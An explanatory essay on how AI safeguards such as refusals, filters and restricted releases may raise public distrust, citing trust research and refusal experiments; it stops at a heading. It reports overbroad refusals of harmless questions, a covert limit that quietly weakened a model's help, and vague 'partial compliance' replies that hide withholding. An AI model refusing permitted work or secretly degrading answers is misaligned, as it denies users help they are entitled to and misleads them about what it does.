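# How safety mechanisms can increase public distrust of an AI system

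## What counts as distrust caused by a safeguard

A safeguard is any measure that a developer takes to stop an AI system from causing harm, whether in the model, the software around it or the company's rules. For example, chatbots decline some requests, separate programs screen what people type, and companies keep some models from the public. Developers use safeguards partly to show that they take harm seriously, but people sometimes respond with suspicion, ridicule or anger rather than greater trust.

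In June 2026 a journalist asked Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had just released, "What is protein?" Even this basic question triggered a downgrade to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. Someone in the journalist's place might find the filter crude, start taking biology questions elsewhere, or decide that Anthropic hides things from its customers. Thinking a filter is crude is very different from thinking its maker is dishonest, but the two are easy to confuse.

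### Trust, distrust and trustworthiness

Trust is the willingness to rely on a system or company when it could let you down. Much of the research on trust in machines goes back to *Trust in automation* (2004), in which the engineers John D. Lee and Katrina See reviewed studies of autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controls. They define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you are vulnerable to it. In their model, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention shapes reliance, which is a behaviour. Other factors also affect reliance. An operator may trust a controller fully and still leave it off because switching it on takes too long. How often people use a chatbot is therefore a poor measure of how far they trust it.

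Distrust is more than a lack of trust. It is the expectation that a system or company will act against your interests or mislead you. The philosopher Jason D'Cruz, in *Trust and Distrust* (2020), calls trust and distrust "contraries rather than contradictories", meaning that a person can't hold both attitudes about the same matter but can hold neither. Someone who has never used a chatbot is usually in that neutral position, without the insecurity, cynicism, contempt or fear that typically come with distrust.

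Some AI researchers go further and treat trust and distrust as two separate scales, so that one person can score high on both. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) cites studies of online banking and online shopping that found the two together. The disagreement with D'Cruz is probably smaller than it looks, because a person may trust a chatbot with a spreadsheet and distrust it on elections, and a questionnaire about "the system" will record both. Either way, a researcher who measures only trust cannot tell whether a safeguard made people suspicious or merely left them unimpressed. According to *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure and report distrust.

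Lee and See use "distrust" for trust that falls short of what a machine can do. By that definition, a pilot who underrates a good autopilot distrusts it, even if the pilot suspects nobody of wrongdoing. A finding of "distrust" in the automation literature may therefore refer to low confidence rather than suspicion.

A system or company is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* (2013), calls the wish for more trust "a stupid aim". She wants more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else, and says the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. On this view, trust is a response to trustworthiness. Judging trustworthiness means asking whether the other party is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. O'Neill would, for example, trust a certain schoolteacher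 to teach reading but not to drive the school minibus.

### The kinds of safeguard

| Safeguard | How it works | What a user meets |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model itself declines all or part of a request | An apology, a partial answer or a lecture |
| Classifier with fallback | A separate program labels requests or answers as allowed or not allowed, and the software hands flagged requests to a less capable model | A notice and a weaker answer |
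| Safety routing | The software sends a message with sensitive content to a different model, whichever model the user chose | A change of manner, sometimes without explanation |
| Monitoring and reporting | The company stores conversations, checks them for misuse and may act on what it finds | Usually nothing, until the company acts |
| Restricted release | The company gives a model only to selected users, or to nobody outside | News of a model that most people cannot use |
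| Ethics board or published policy | Advisers or written rules limit what the company builds and sells | Appointments, documents and announcements |

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-point scale for the severity of refusals. A direct answer scores 1, and a hedged or partial reply that offers a safe alternative scores 2. A plain "can't" or "won't" scores 3, and a refusal that cites policy scores 4. At 5, the model blocks safe neighbouring requests as well, scolds the user or ends the conversation. A study that counts all of these as "refusal" will average over very different experiences.

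A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard treats as harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is an ordinary programming question despite the word "kill". When developers train a model more heavily to reject dangerous requests, it also tends to reject more harmless requests that resemble them.

Some false positives are deliberate, though. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. Its classifier is trained on data made from written rules about allowed and disallowed content. Anthropic also chose to block a safety margin of questions that were close to the dangerous material but very likely harmless, and the journalist's protein question fell within that margin. The company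 judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August 2026 it narrowed the margin, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its own tests.

Companies also combine these measures. In April 2026, Anthropic decided to restrict the release of Claude Mythos and not offer it to the general public. It used strict classifiers on Fable 5, which has the same underlying hacking abilities.

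### Four reactions, and who has them

Annoyance is the feeling most often mistaken for distrust. Soon after the launch of Fable 5, the security specialist Matt Suiche complained that the model refused ordinary code review and that asking for secure code was enough to get a user downgraded. Yet *Блокує безпечні промпти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report by InternetUA, relates that Suiche also thought the strictness was justified, because he believed a company should start with tight limits and loosen them rather than let an attacker's request through. He was annoyed but accepted the company's reasons, so his complaint should not be counted as evidence of distrust.

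Relying less on an AI's answers is a behavior, and it doesn't imply suspicion. A user who meets a clumsy filter may check the reply against a textbook or take biology questions to another product without suspecting anyone of anything. D'Cruz borrows a test from the philosopher Katherine Hawley: if you find that you wrongly distrusted someone, you owe them an apology, but if you were only mistaken about their habits, you don't. Hawley ties trust and distrust to commitments, and a user who stops asking a chatbot about enzymes has not accused anyone of breaking a commitment.

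Distrust of the system is the expectation that its output will mislead, for instance by quietly leaving things out. Distrust of the company is the expectation that its people will lie, break promises or put their own interests first. The two are hard to separate in practice. *Humble Machines* (2022) points out that AI systems have no beliefs or feelings about anyone, but that people read such attitudes into them and can reasonably ascribe them to the system's owners. The difference still matters because doubts about competence can stay within one subject, D'Cruz argues, while doubts about goodwill tend to spread. A user who thinks the biology filter is crude may keep asking Fable 5 about tax, but one who thinks Anthropic is dishonest has a reason to doubt the tax answers too, along with whatever the company publishes about safety.

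A careful study therefore has to measure each reaction separately and specify whose reaction it is, because one safeguard can please one audience and alienate another. Users experience the interruptions, while researchers need to know what they are testing, which they often did not with Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or handed them to a weaker model. Some testers also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic now required all users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days.

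Governments may see the same measures differently. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 after withdrawing it, the company reported that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong". In the same announcement, it also acknowledged that a new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding. The public mostly hears about safeguards second-hand. Pollsters can ask people whether they trust AI companies, but O'Neill thinks "To do what?" is the sensible reply to such questions.

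### The causal claim

A safeguard has caused distrust if distrust is higher than it would be without the safeguard, or higher than it would be with the same safeguard presented differently. These two comparisons can give opposite results. In an invented example, 30 in 100 users distrust a chatbot with no filter, 25 distrust it with a filter and a clear notice, and 28 distrust it with a filter that works silently until users find out about it. The silent filter lowers distrust compared with no filter, but raises it compared with a filter that users are told about. If distrust had instead risen above 30 with both versions of the filter, better wording alone would not have solved the problem, and the developer would have had to consider narrowing the filter or dropping it.

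"Without the safeguard" also needs defining, because it could refer to several situations. The most obvious is that the same model answers everything. Another is that the model is released later, which is the alternative Anthropic describes for Fable 5. A third is that somebody uses an unguarded model in an attack, after which distrust might rise steeply. Most people would have trouble imagining the third situation when a model has just refused to discuss protein with them.

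A report of a real incident is seldom enough to settle either comparison. Nobody can observe how the same users would have reacted that week to a Fable 5 without filters. The launch also brought several changes at once (classifiers, fallback and the 30-day storage of conversations), and any of them could have caused the anger. People who post complaints are not a random sample of users. Distrust may even cause the bad reaction to a safeguard rather than result from it. D'Cruz, citing the philosopher Trudy Govier, notes that people who already distrust someone are suspicious even of that person's good behaviour. A person who disliked Anthropic in May could have seen the June filters as confirmation of that opinion.

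Cases in which a company changes only how it presents a safeguard come closer to isolating the cause of distrust. Anthropic at first covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for some AI research, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune*, and soon promised to make the limit visible. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the new openness but still wanted the restriction removed, so at least one critic objected to both the secrecy and the safeguard. But the change came with an apology and wide publicity, and their effects can't be separated from the effect of the openness itself.

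O'Neill's work on public institutions has the same difficulty. In a lecture on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she observes that trust declined over two or three decades of increasingly strict accountability, and suspects that stricter accountability was the wrong remedy. The fact that both happened over the same decades does not establish that one caused the other, so the lecture does not establish a similar effect for AI safeguards. In the 2013 talk, O'Neill herself found little evidence in the polls that trust had declined at all.

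An experiment can show more reliably than incident reports whether a safeguard caused distrust, because the researcher controls the comparison. Participants ask the same question and are randomly assigned to receive an answer, a bare refusal, or a refusal with a reason. With enough participants, the groups differ, on average, only in what the researcher varied, so a difference in distrust between them is an effect of the safeguard or its wording. But ten minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot is unlike months of paid use, and participants with nothing at stake in the answer are not very vulnerable to it. Incident reports are still the better source on how suspicion builds and spreads.

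### When lower trust is a gain

A fall in trust is bad only if the earlier level was right. Lee and See call a person's trust in a machine calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, and overtrust when it exceeds that. In their examples of overtrust, pilots failed to take over from an autopilot as it flew an Airbus A320 into the ground, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Too little trust can also cause problems, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

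Suppose a user treats a chatbot's medical answers as final until it refuses to answer one question and the user asks a pharmacist instead. The user now trusts the chatbot less and is better off. Ideally, trust falls only where the system is weak, which Lee and See call functional specificity. If the user also stopped believing the chatbot's arithmetic, that would be an overcorrection.

Distrust can likewise be deserved or undeserved. It is deserved when the system or company really would mislead people or act against their interests. D'Cruz, drawing on Govier, includes deception, broken promises, manipulation and a lack of concern for others among the grounds for it. A researcher who suspected during the covert phase that Fable 5 was secretly giving worse help than it could was correct. An ethics board that changes nothing also deserves suspicion. But someone who concluded from the protein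 episode that Anthropic wanted to hide basic facts about nutrition would be wrong, because the cause was an overbroad filter against biological weapons. Undeserved distrust can do harm. O'Neill gives the example of parents who refused the MMR vaccine and exposed their own and other people's children to measles.

Finding the cause of distrust doesn't establish whether the distrust is deserved. A perfectly run experiment might show that a refusal made people suspect a company of dishonesty, but someone would still have to examine what the company does to learn whether they were right.

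## Proposed reasons why a safeguard lowers trust

Psychologists, economists and marketing researchers have proposed at least six reasons why a protective measure might make people more suspicious. Most come from research on other subjects, such as phone masts, advertisements and car airbags, so applying them to AI involves some guesswork. The six are compatible, and several could apply to a single refusal. But they call for different remedies, some of which conflict.

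### The safeguard reveals a hazard

People who don't know how dangerous an AI system is may think it more dangerous when they see a prominent safeguard, because they assume that firms take more precautions with dangerous products. Similarly, someone who sees a new security guard outside a shop may conclude that there has been a robbery.

Some invented figures show how this could happen to perfectly reasonable people. Suppose the public thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is dangerous. People also believe that a firm would add a conspicuous safeguard to a dangerous system with probability 0.8 and to a harmless one with probability 0.3. Of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be dangerous, and 80 of those would get the safeguard. The other 900 would be harmless, and 270 of those would get it too. That makes 350 systems with the safeguard, of which 80 are dangerous, or about 23%. Bayes'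 rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(danger | safeguard) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.35 ≈ 0.23

The safeguard presumably also prevents some harm. People first expected harm of 0.10 × H and now expect 0.23 × H × (1 − s), where H is the harm a dangerous system would do with no safeguard and s is the share of that harm they believe the safeguard stops. Expected harm falls only if s is more than about 56%. Someone who thinks the filter stops half the harm will feel less safe after hearing about it, while someone who thinks it stops three quarters will feel safer.

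The result depends on the gap between the 0.8 and the 0.3. If firms added the safeguard to 70% of harmless systems, the chance of danger would rise only to about 11%, and the safeguard would need to stop only about 11% of the harm to offset that rise. If the law required the safeguard on every system, people could infer nothing about danger from its presence. If this explanation is right, an unusual safeguard should alarm people more than a routine one, and it should alarm them most when they doubt that it works.

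Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, tested whether precautions against "electrosmog", the electromagnetic fields from mobile phones and their masts, build trust and so reduce fear, or whether people take them as a cue that the risk is real. In the first experiment, 246 people, mostly young, read that an international commission considered the current exposure limits adequate. Some also read about a precaution, such as Switzerland making its limits ten times stricter or communities wanting masts kept away from schools, and they felt more threatened than those who did not. In a second experiment with 84 people, the precaution was to involve residents in choosing sites for masts. Those who read about it had less trust in public health protection, but their sense of threat was not reliably higher. The second result fits poorly with the hazard explanation,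 in which fear comes first and distrust follows, although a sample of 84 could easily miss a modest rise in fear.

Later work has weakened the case. A 2020 systematic review, summarised in *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?*, found that precautionary advice had no significant effect on general fear of these fields, small effects on fear of phones and masts, and inconsistent effects on trust. In the newest and much larger test, reported in *RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026) gave 2,169 people in Germany and Greece either basic information or the same information plus tips for reducing their own exposure. The tips did not lower trust or increase worry, though readers did rate the risk higher for people who take no precautions.

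This result offers AI developers only limited reassurance. Tips describe precautions readers can take themselves, and Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues found that they made people feel more able to protect themselves. A company's filter gives users nothing to do, so it is more like the official precautions that did backfire in the 2005 experiments.

### People suspect a selfish motive

A safeguard can also lead people to ask what the company gets out of it. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) argues that people learn over time how marketers try to influence them and use this knowledge to cope with new attempts. Once people recognise an act as a tactic, it takes on a different meaning. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* (Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant listing with no hygiene grade. A naive customer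 may assume the gap is a glitch, but one who knows why a restaurant might leave the grade out will suspect something worse.

Customers can easily find self-interested motives for an AI company's safeguards. Handing a question to a weaker model may save money, refusing medical questions may protect the company from lawsuits, and calling a model too dangerous to release advertises its power. A company can have these motives and still sincerely care about safety, but a suspicious customer may well consider only the first motive that comes to mind.

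In *The Washing Knowledge Model*, Nielsen, Bellger and Siems extend the theory to companies' displays of virtue. They propose that people who have heard of greenwashing learn to look for every kind of "washing", which would include ethics washing, the display of ethical commitments that change nothing. The paper is conceptual and has no data on this. They also describe a side effect called greenhushing, in which companies hide real environmental work for fear of being accused of greenwashing. An AI company could have the same reason to keep quiet about a real safeguard.

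If suspicion of the company's motives causes the distrust, people should be more distrustful when the company visibly gains more from the safeguard. A filter that also cuts the company's computing bill should cause more distrust than an equally strict filter that loses customers. Nielsen and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people questioned a salesperson's honesty more when the motive was easy to see.

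But knowing about persuasion doesn't always make people cynical. *Beyond Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2017) found across four studies that thinking about a persuasion tactic could make people rate a seller and its offer more favourably if the tactic was credible. Presumably, knowing the tricks helps people notice when someone isn't using one.

### Cheap and costly signals

A tactic's credibility depends largely on who else could use it. If sincere and insincere firms can make a statement equally easily, hearing it doesn't help the audience tell which kind of firm is speaking. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of AI firms are sincere about safety and that 90% of each kind announce that safety comes first. A listener who hears the announcement should still think there is a 50% chance that the firm is sincere. Now suppose 60% of sincere firms, but only 20% of insincere ones,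 would let outside testers publish whatever they find. A firm that does so has a 75% chance of being sincere.

In signaling theory, the first kind of signal is called cheap and the second costly. The expense matters less than how much riskier the signal is for an insincere firm than for a sincere one. A rich company can pay for a glossy safety report whatever its intentions, but letting testers publish freely is a much greater risk for a firm with something to hide. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science study, also starts from the problem that people discount claims about private information when they know the speaker has a reason to misrepresent it.

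CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in a 2023 policy brief. It defines costly signals as statements or actions whose sender pays a political, reputational or financial price for failing to follow through, and it distinguishes four kinds:

- **Tying hands:** making a public commitment, for example to test a model, that would be embarrassing to break.
- **Sunk costs:** paying at the start, for example for testing facilities.
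- **Instalment costs:** taking on a future expense, such as continuing verification.
- **Reducible costs:** paying at the start for something that may earn the money back, such as research into more interpretable models.

Reducible costs, meaning investments that eventually pay for themselves, give a doubtful public little evidence of a company's sincerity, because an insincere firm would also want to make them. A promise constrains a company only if somebody would notice a breach and penalize the company for it.

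Experiments give the theory partial support. In *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action*, players chose whether to join groups that required a costly signal before a game in which they could contribute to a common pot. The cost mostly deterred players with selfish strategies. But in the high-cost condition, groups whose members could see the signals earned no more than groups whose signals were hidden, so the cost seems to have worked by keeping selfish players out, and displaying it added little. This suggests that a demanding safety commitment could improve the behaviour of the AI companies that accept it without making much impression on the public.

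A costly safeguard may also increase fear. If a company gives up a month's revenue to hold back a model, the public has some reason to think that the company is sincere and that the model is dangerous, so someone could reasonably trust the company more but the model less.

### People resent losing a freedom

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966 to explain why people push back against attempts to control them. *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames* describes reactance as an unpleasant state that drives a person to win back a lost or threatened freedom, even when doing so brings no benefit. When someone threatens or removes a freedom that a person believes they have, the person becomes angry and may want the forbidden thing more, try to get it anyway, or refuse to do what they are told.

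A refusal may threaten a chatbot user's freedom to ask about anything legal, and safety routing may threaten the freedom to choose which model answers. The user may respond by rephrasing the question repeatedly, looking for a way around the filter, or switching to a product with fewer limits. This reactance, like ordinary annoyance, becomes distrust only if the user decides that the company has bad intentions.

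The review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists threats to freedom and concern about deception as separate motives for resisting a message. A user who fully believes that a filter exists to prevent bioterrorism may still resent it for limiting their freedom. A more sincere explanation from the company would not address that complaint.

People probably mind a safeguard more when they value the freedom it takes away. *When Visual Communication Backfires*, a study of environmental appeals in Switzerland, cites figures in which 81% of residents would pay more for local and seasonal products but only 40% would give up their car. A filter on all biology would probably bother more people than a filter on nerve-agent recipes, because students want help with their homework and hardly anyone wants the recipes. People whose chatbot answered biology questions last month are also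 likely to react worse to a new filter than newcomers who encounter it on their first day. Developers could test this directly because they know when each account was opened.

There is some evidence of reactance to chatbots, but it concerns their manner more than their safeguards. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) describes how people responded to chatbots that challenged their choices. One participant found it strange that the chatbot questioned a decision not to vote, and another complained that it "was not doing what I asked it to do". Some called the tone rude or aggressive. One participant began to doubt the chatbot's reliability because of its odd wording, so irritation with its manner may have affected judgements of its competence. These are individual comments, though, and other participants found the chatbot playful.

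### Innocent users feel accused

A refusal can imply that a user who asked an innocent question may have meant harm, just as a guard who stops one shopper and searches their bag implies that the shopper may have stolen something. A locked door does not have this effect because it restricts everyone.

The best-known evidence is a laboratory game in Kosfeld and Falk (2006), *The Hidden Costs of Control*, in which one player, the agent, chose how much effort to make for another, the principal. Effort cost the agent money and earned money for the principal, who could either leave the choice open or impose a minimum. Most agents did less when the principal imposed a minimum. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their autonomy, so the game doesn't show which of the two caused the reaction. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020), in *Reactions to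 (the absence of) control and workplace arrangements*, report that agents in this game could choose any effort up to 120, and that minimums of 5 or 10 significantly lowered the principal's earnings, while a minimum of 20 did not.

In Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer's version of the game, effort rose with the required minimum, and principals earned the most by imposing the highest minimum available. Control was also more effective when the players were online than when they sat in the same laboratory, which Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer link to the greater distance between them. A chatbot user and an AI company are very distant, so a safeguard may insult users less than the original game suggests. But a chatbot converses like a person, which could reduce that distance.

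*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports interviews with people who had used chatbots for mental health support. Many felt that the system had wrongly classed them as risky, and they described feeling frustrated, insulted and watched. One had been talking about how alcohol affects people as they age, and the chatbot treated this as a request for medical advice. This person accepted that some safeguards are necessary, but thought that current refusals seemed designed for malicious users and missed the chance to work with genuine ones.

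A little arithmetic shows why there are so many innocent people to offend. Suppose that users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. (These figures are also invented for illustration.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
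| All requests | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

About 99% of the flagged requests are innocent, even though the classifier judges about 99% of all requests correctly. Catching every harmful request would barely change this, because innocent requests far outnumber harmful ones. To make even half of the flags correct, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 10,500.

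The developer sees that the filter stops 95 of every 100 harmful requests, but an innocent user sees only their own flags, all of which are mistakes. Someone who sends 500 harmless requests a month would get five false flags on average. A nurse or a chemistry teacher would probably get many more, since false flags are more common on sensitive subjects.

If safeguards lower trust by making users feel accused, the wording of a refusal should matter a great deal. "Our filter blocks this whole topic and often makes mistakes" should lower trust less than "we detected possible misuse", even if the same filter triggered both messages. Innocent users should also react worse than users who intended misuse. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) offers little support for this last prediction. In its experiment, the user's intent hardly affected people's ethical judgements, while the style of the reply affected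 them strongly.

### Concealment feels like betrayal

People dislike harm more when it comes from something they relied on for protection. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) defines betrayal aversion as a strong dislike of violations of trust. It describes an experiment in which participants chose between two cars. With the first car's airbag, the risk of dying in a serious accident was 2%. With the second car's airbag, it was 1%, plus a 0.01% risk that the airbag itself would kill someone who would otherwise have survived. The second car is safer, with a total risk of 1.01%, but *Safety First?* (Gershoff and Koehler, 2011) describes a tendency among consumers to choose the less protective option in cases like this.

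The airbag's risk was disclosed, so concealment doesn't explain the experiment's result. The experiment suggests that people react more strongly to a fault in a safeguard than to an equal fault elsewhere. A filter that worsens someone's answer without telling them may upset them more than an ordinary error in the same answer. Aimone and colleagues also report that people see a greater betrayal when the betrayer had a duty to protect. For example, people see treason by a military officer as a greater betrayal than treason by an orchestra conductor. A company that advertises its care for users could therefore expect a harsher reaction to the same failure than a company that doesn't.

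People seem to mind the risk of being betrayed by a person more than an equal risk from chance. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) offered people in six countries a gamble that depended either on chance or on another person's decision, with the same payoffs and probabilities. People were less willing to take the gamble when it depended on a person. But individuals vary widely. Of the 56 students whom Aimone and colleagues tested, 45% demanded better odds to trust a person than to trust chance, 23% treated the two alike, and 32% were more willing to take the risk with a person.

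Concealment matters because people draw conclusions from what someone has left out. Economists call a strict version of this idea unraveling. A buyer who sees no quality rating first assumes that the product is average. The buyer then realises that a seller with an above-average rating would have shown it, so the product must be in the lower half. The buyer repeats this reasoning within the lower half, and so on, until they assume the worst. Real people rarely go that far. Gurney and colleagues cite research which found that audiences were not suspicious enough of films that studios released without showing them to critics first, and that these films did better at the box office than similar ones with reviews.

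People are more suspicious of missing information in conversation. In experiments by Gurney and colleagues, participants considered a restaurant whose hygiene grade was missing. Those who encountered the gap in a conversation, including one with Google's voice assistant, rated the restaurant lower and were more likely to remember the omission than those who saw it in a table. Chatbots could provoke the same suspicion when they withhold information. The comparison is imperfect because a restaurant has an obvious commercial reason to hide a bad grade, while an AI company can withhold a recipe for a toxin to prevent harm.

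A hidden safeguard should therefore harm trust little until users discover it and a lot afterwards, and the users who trusted the company most should feel the most betrayed. Anthropic's covert limit on Claude Fable 5 is an obvious case for testing these predictions.

### Trust is easier to lose than to gain

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1993) argued that public conflict over risks is a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by technological and social changes that steadily destroy trust, rather than a result of ignorance or irrationality. He also argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. In his research on nuclear energy, bad events affected people's reported trust far more than good ones.

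A filter may lower trust even if it does far more good than harm, because the public hears mainly about the harm. People rarely hear about the attacks a filter prevents, but they can photograph and share a specific failure, such as a chatbot refusing to say what protein is.

The asymmetry doesn't explain why people see a safeguard as bad news, so it has to be combined with one of the other explanations. It would also need to be very large to matter at low error rates. With the invented 1% false-positive rate, a user gets 99 ordinary replies for each wrongly flagged one, so trust would fall over time only if a false flag lowered it more than 99 times as much as an ordinary reply raised it. That could still happen if ordinary replies barely raise trust, since users expect a paid product to work.

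Later surveys support the asymmetry but complicate it. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found it again in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which the effect of news on trust depended on people's existing trust in the industry as well as on whether the news was good or bad. A single mistaken refusal may therefore do little to lower trust among people who already trust the company. If Slovic is right, an apology or a corrected filter should win back less trust than the original mistake lost.

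### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations differ most over openness. Suppose a company considers telling users that it has a filter and why. Whether this is wise depends on which explanation is correct:

| Source of distrust | Likely effect of openness | More promising remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed hazard | Harmful, unless people believe the filter works | Evidence of how much harm it stops |
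| Selfish motive | Small, if any firm could say the same | A commitment that would hurt an insincere firm |
| Lost freedom | Small, or harmful if it draws attention to the limit | A narrower filter or more choice |
| Accusation | Good or bad, depending on the wording | Fewer false positives |
| Betrayal | Helpful, if it comes before users find out | Early and complete notice |
| Easier loss than gain | Mixed: more bad news now, less risk of a scandal later | Preventing mistakes, since repair is slow |

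Early evidence suggests that people react better to refusals when the system is open about them. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants viewed refusals less negatively when they came with explanations. How often the system refused made no overall difference, which is surprising if each wrong refusal adds to people's resentment. These exploratory results concern people's opinion of refusals rather than their trust in a company. Similarly, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites research in which people found brief denials more frustrating than replies that informed or redirected them. But a reply that redirects someone also gives them part of what they asked for, so it could be less frustrating because it restores some freedom rather than because it is open.

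Openness about the filter can also raise trust in the company while lowering trust in the model. For example, a notice explaining that the model could help someone build a weapon may make the company seem more honest and the model more frightening. These effects can cancel out, so an experiment on warnings or privacy notices that asks only one question about trust could miss both.

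## Experiments and user votes on refusals

Refusals are probably the easiest AI safeguard to study, because researchers can show people different replies to the same question and ask what they think of each. Studies find fairly consistently that people dislike refusals and that the wording affects how much. It is less clear whether refusals cause distrust, since most of these studies measured satisfaction, not distrust.

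### One question, five replies

*Let Them Down Easy!* reports an experiment in which 480 people in the United States each put eight ready-made questions to chatbots and rated the replies, for a total of 3,840 ratings. The questions sounded neutral, but each came with a motive for the participant to imagine. For example, participants who asked "What are some interesting experiments with household chemicals?" imagined either an innocent motive, as a science teacher who wanted safe experiments for a class, or a malicious one, as someone who wanted to cause dangerous reactions.

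Every participant saw four full answers and four refusals, one of each kind in the table below. For some participants, the chatbots answered the innocent questions and refused the malicious ones, and for the others they did the opposite. Participants rated each reply from 1 to 7 on qualities such as helpfulness, ethical appropriateness and frustration, and said how likely they were to use the chatbot again.

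The replies in this table are invented examples that follow the study's definitions. The scores are average ratings across all the study's questions, calculated from its regression results.

| Kind of reply | Invented example | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full answer | "Stir vinegar into red cabbage water and it turns pink. Baking soda turns it blue-green." | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
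| Partial compliance | "Many everyday substances react with each other, and the results can include bubbles, heat or a change of colour." | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't suggest experiments, because some household products give off toxic gas when mixed." | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Redirection | "I can't suggest experiments, but I can explain how to store cleaning products safely." | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
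| Direct refusal | "I can't help with that." | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |

Participants liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone malicious. Partial compliance came second on every measure. Compared with a full answer, partial compliance lowered satisfaction by 1.4 points, while a direct refusal lowered it by 3.5. Frustration rose by 1.1 points with partial compliance and by 2.9 with a direct refusal. The paper's headline claim that partial compliance cuts negative perceptions by more than half refers to the size of these changes, not the number of unhappy people.

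The kind of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found it, while the user's motive accounted for only 0.04%. Motive also made no measurable difference to satisfaction or frustration. The best predictor of satisfaction was whether the reply matched the participant's expectations, which accounted for 73% of the variation. But participants rated satisfaction and expectation match in the same short survey, and someone pleased with a reply will probably rate it highly on both.

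The user's motive mattered more than these averages imply. According to the paper's coefficients, people rated a direct refusal about 1.1 points lower for ethical appropriateness when the request was innocent than when it was malicious, and about 0.7 points lower for satisfaction. The differences were small for partial compliance. The paper concludes the opposite, that malicious users reacted worse to refusals, but its regression can't support this. The regression is meant to estimate separate effects for the motive, the refusal and whether the chatbot refused the right person, which isn't possible because the first two determine the third.

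Innocent people therefore seemed to mind a flat refusal more, as we would expect if refusals make them feel accused. Another possible reason is that the participants whose innocent questions were refused also saw the same chatbots answer malicious ones, which may have made the refusals look absurd.

### The trouble with partial compliance

The study defines partial compliance as a reply that "appears cooperative" but is deliberately vague or incomplete and never mentions refusing. Participants rated it as slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave its reason, presumably because they didn't know the chatbot was holding something back. These ratings therefore don't show that chatbots should give vague answers.

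Each participant rated a reply immediately after reading it, so if a hidden safeguard reduces trust mainly after users discover it, the experiment could not have detected this. Partial compliance could satisfy users more than the other three refusals yet reduce their trust the most.

The experiment didn't include a more honest version, which would give the same general information and say that it leaves out the details. Redirection comes closest, but it offers information on a different topic, and a teacher who wants experiments has little use for advice on storing bleach. People might like the honest version nearly as much as the vague one, or most of the advantage might disappear once they know they are getting less than they asked for.

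The same paper tested nine language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old. The models seldom used partial compliance. Reward models, which score a language model's replies during training, often ranked partial compliance below other kinds of refusal. The paper treats these low scores as a gap between how developers train models and what users want. But partial compliance involves dishonesty, so the low scores may be a good thing.

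An earlier paper, *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), compared four styles of denial in two studies, one about requests that a model was unable to fulfil and one about requests that its policies ruled out. Participants found brief denials with no reason the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked denials that redirected them to something else. In the later experiment, redirection did no better than giving a reason, perhaps because the alternatives offered were less attractive.

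### Votes in Chatbot Arena

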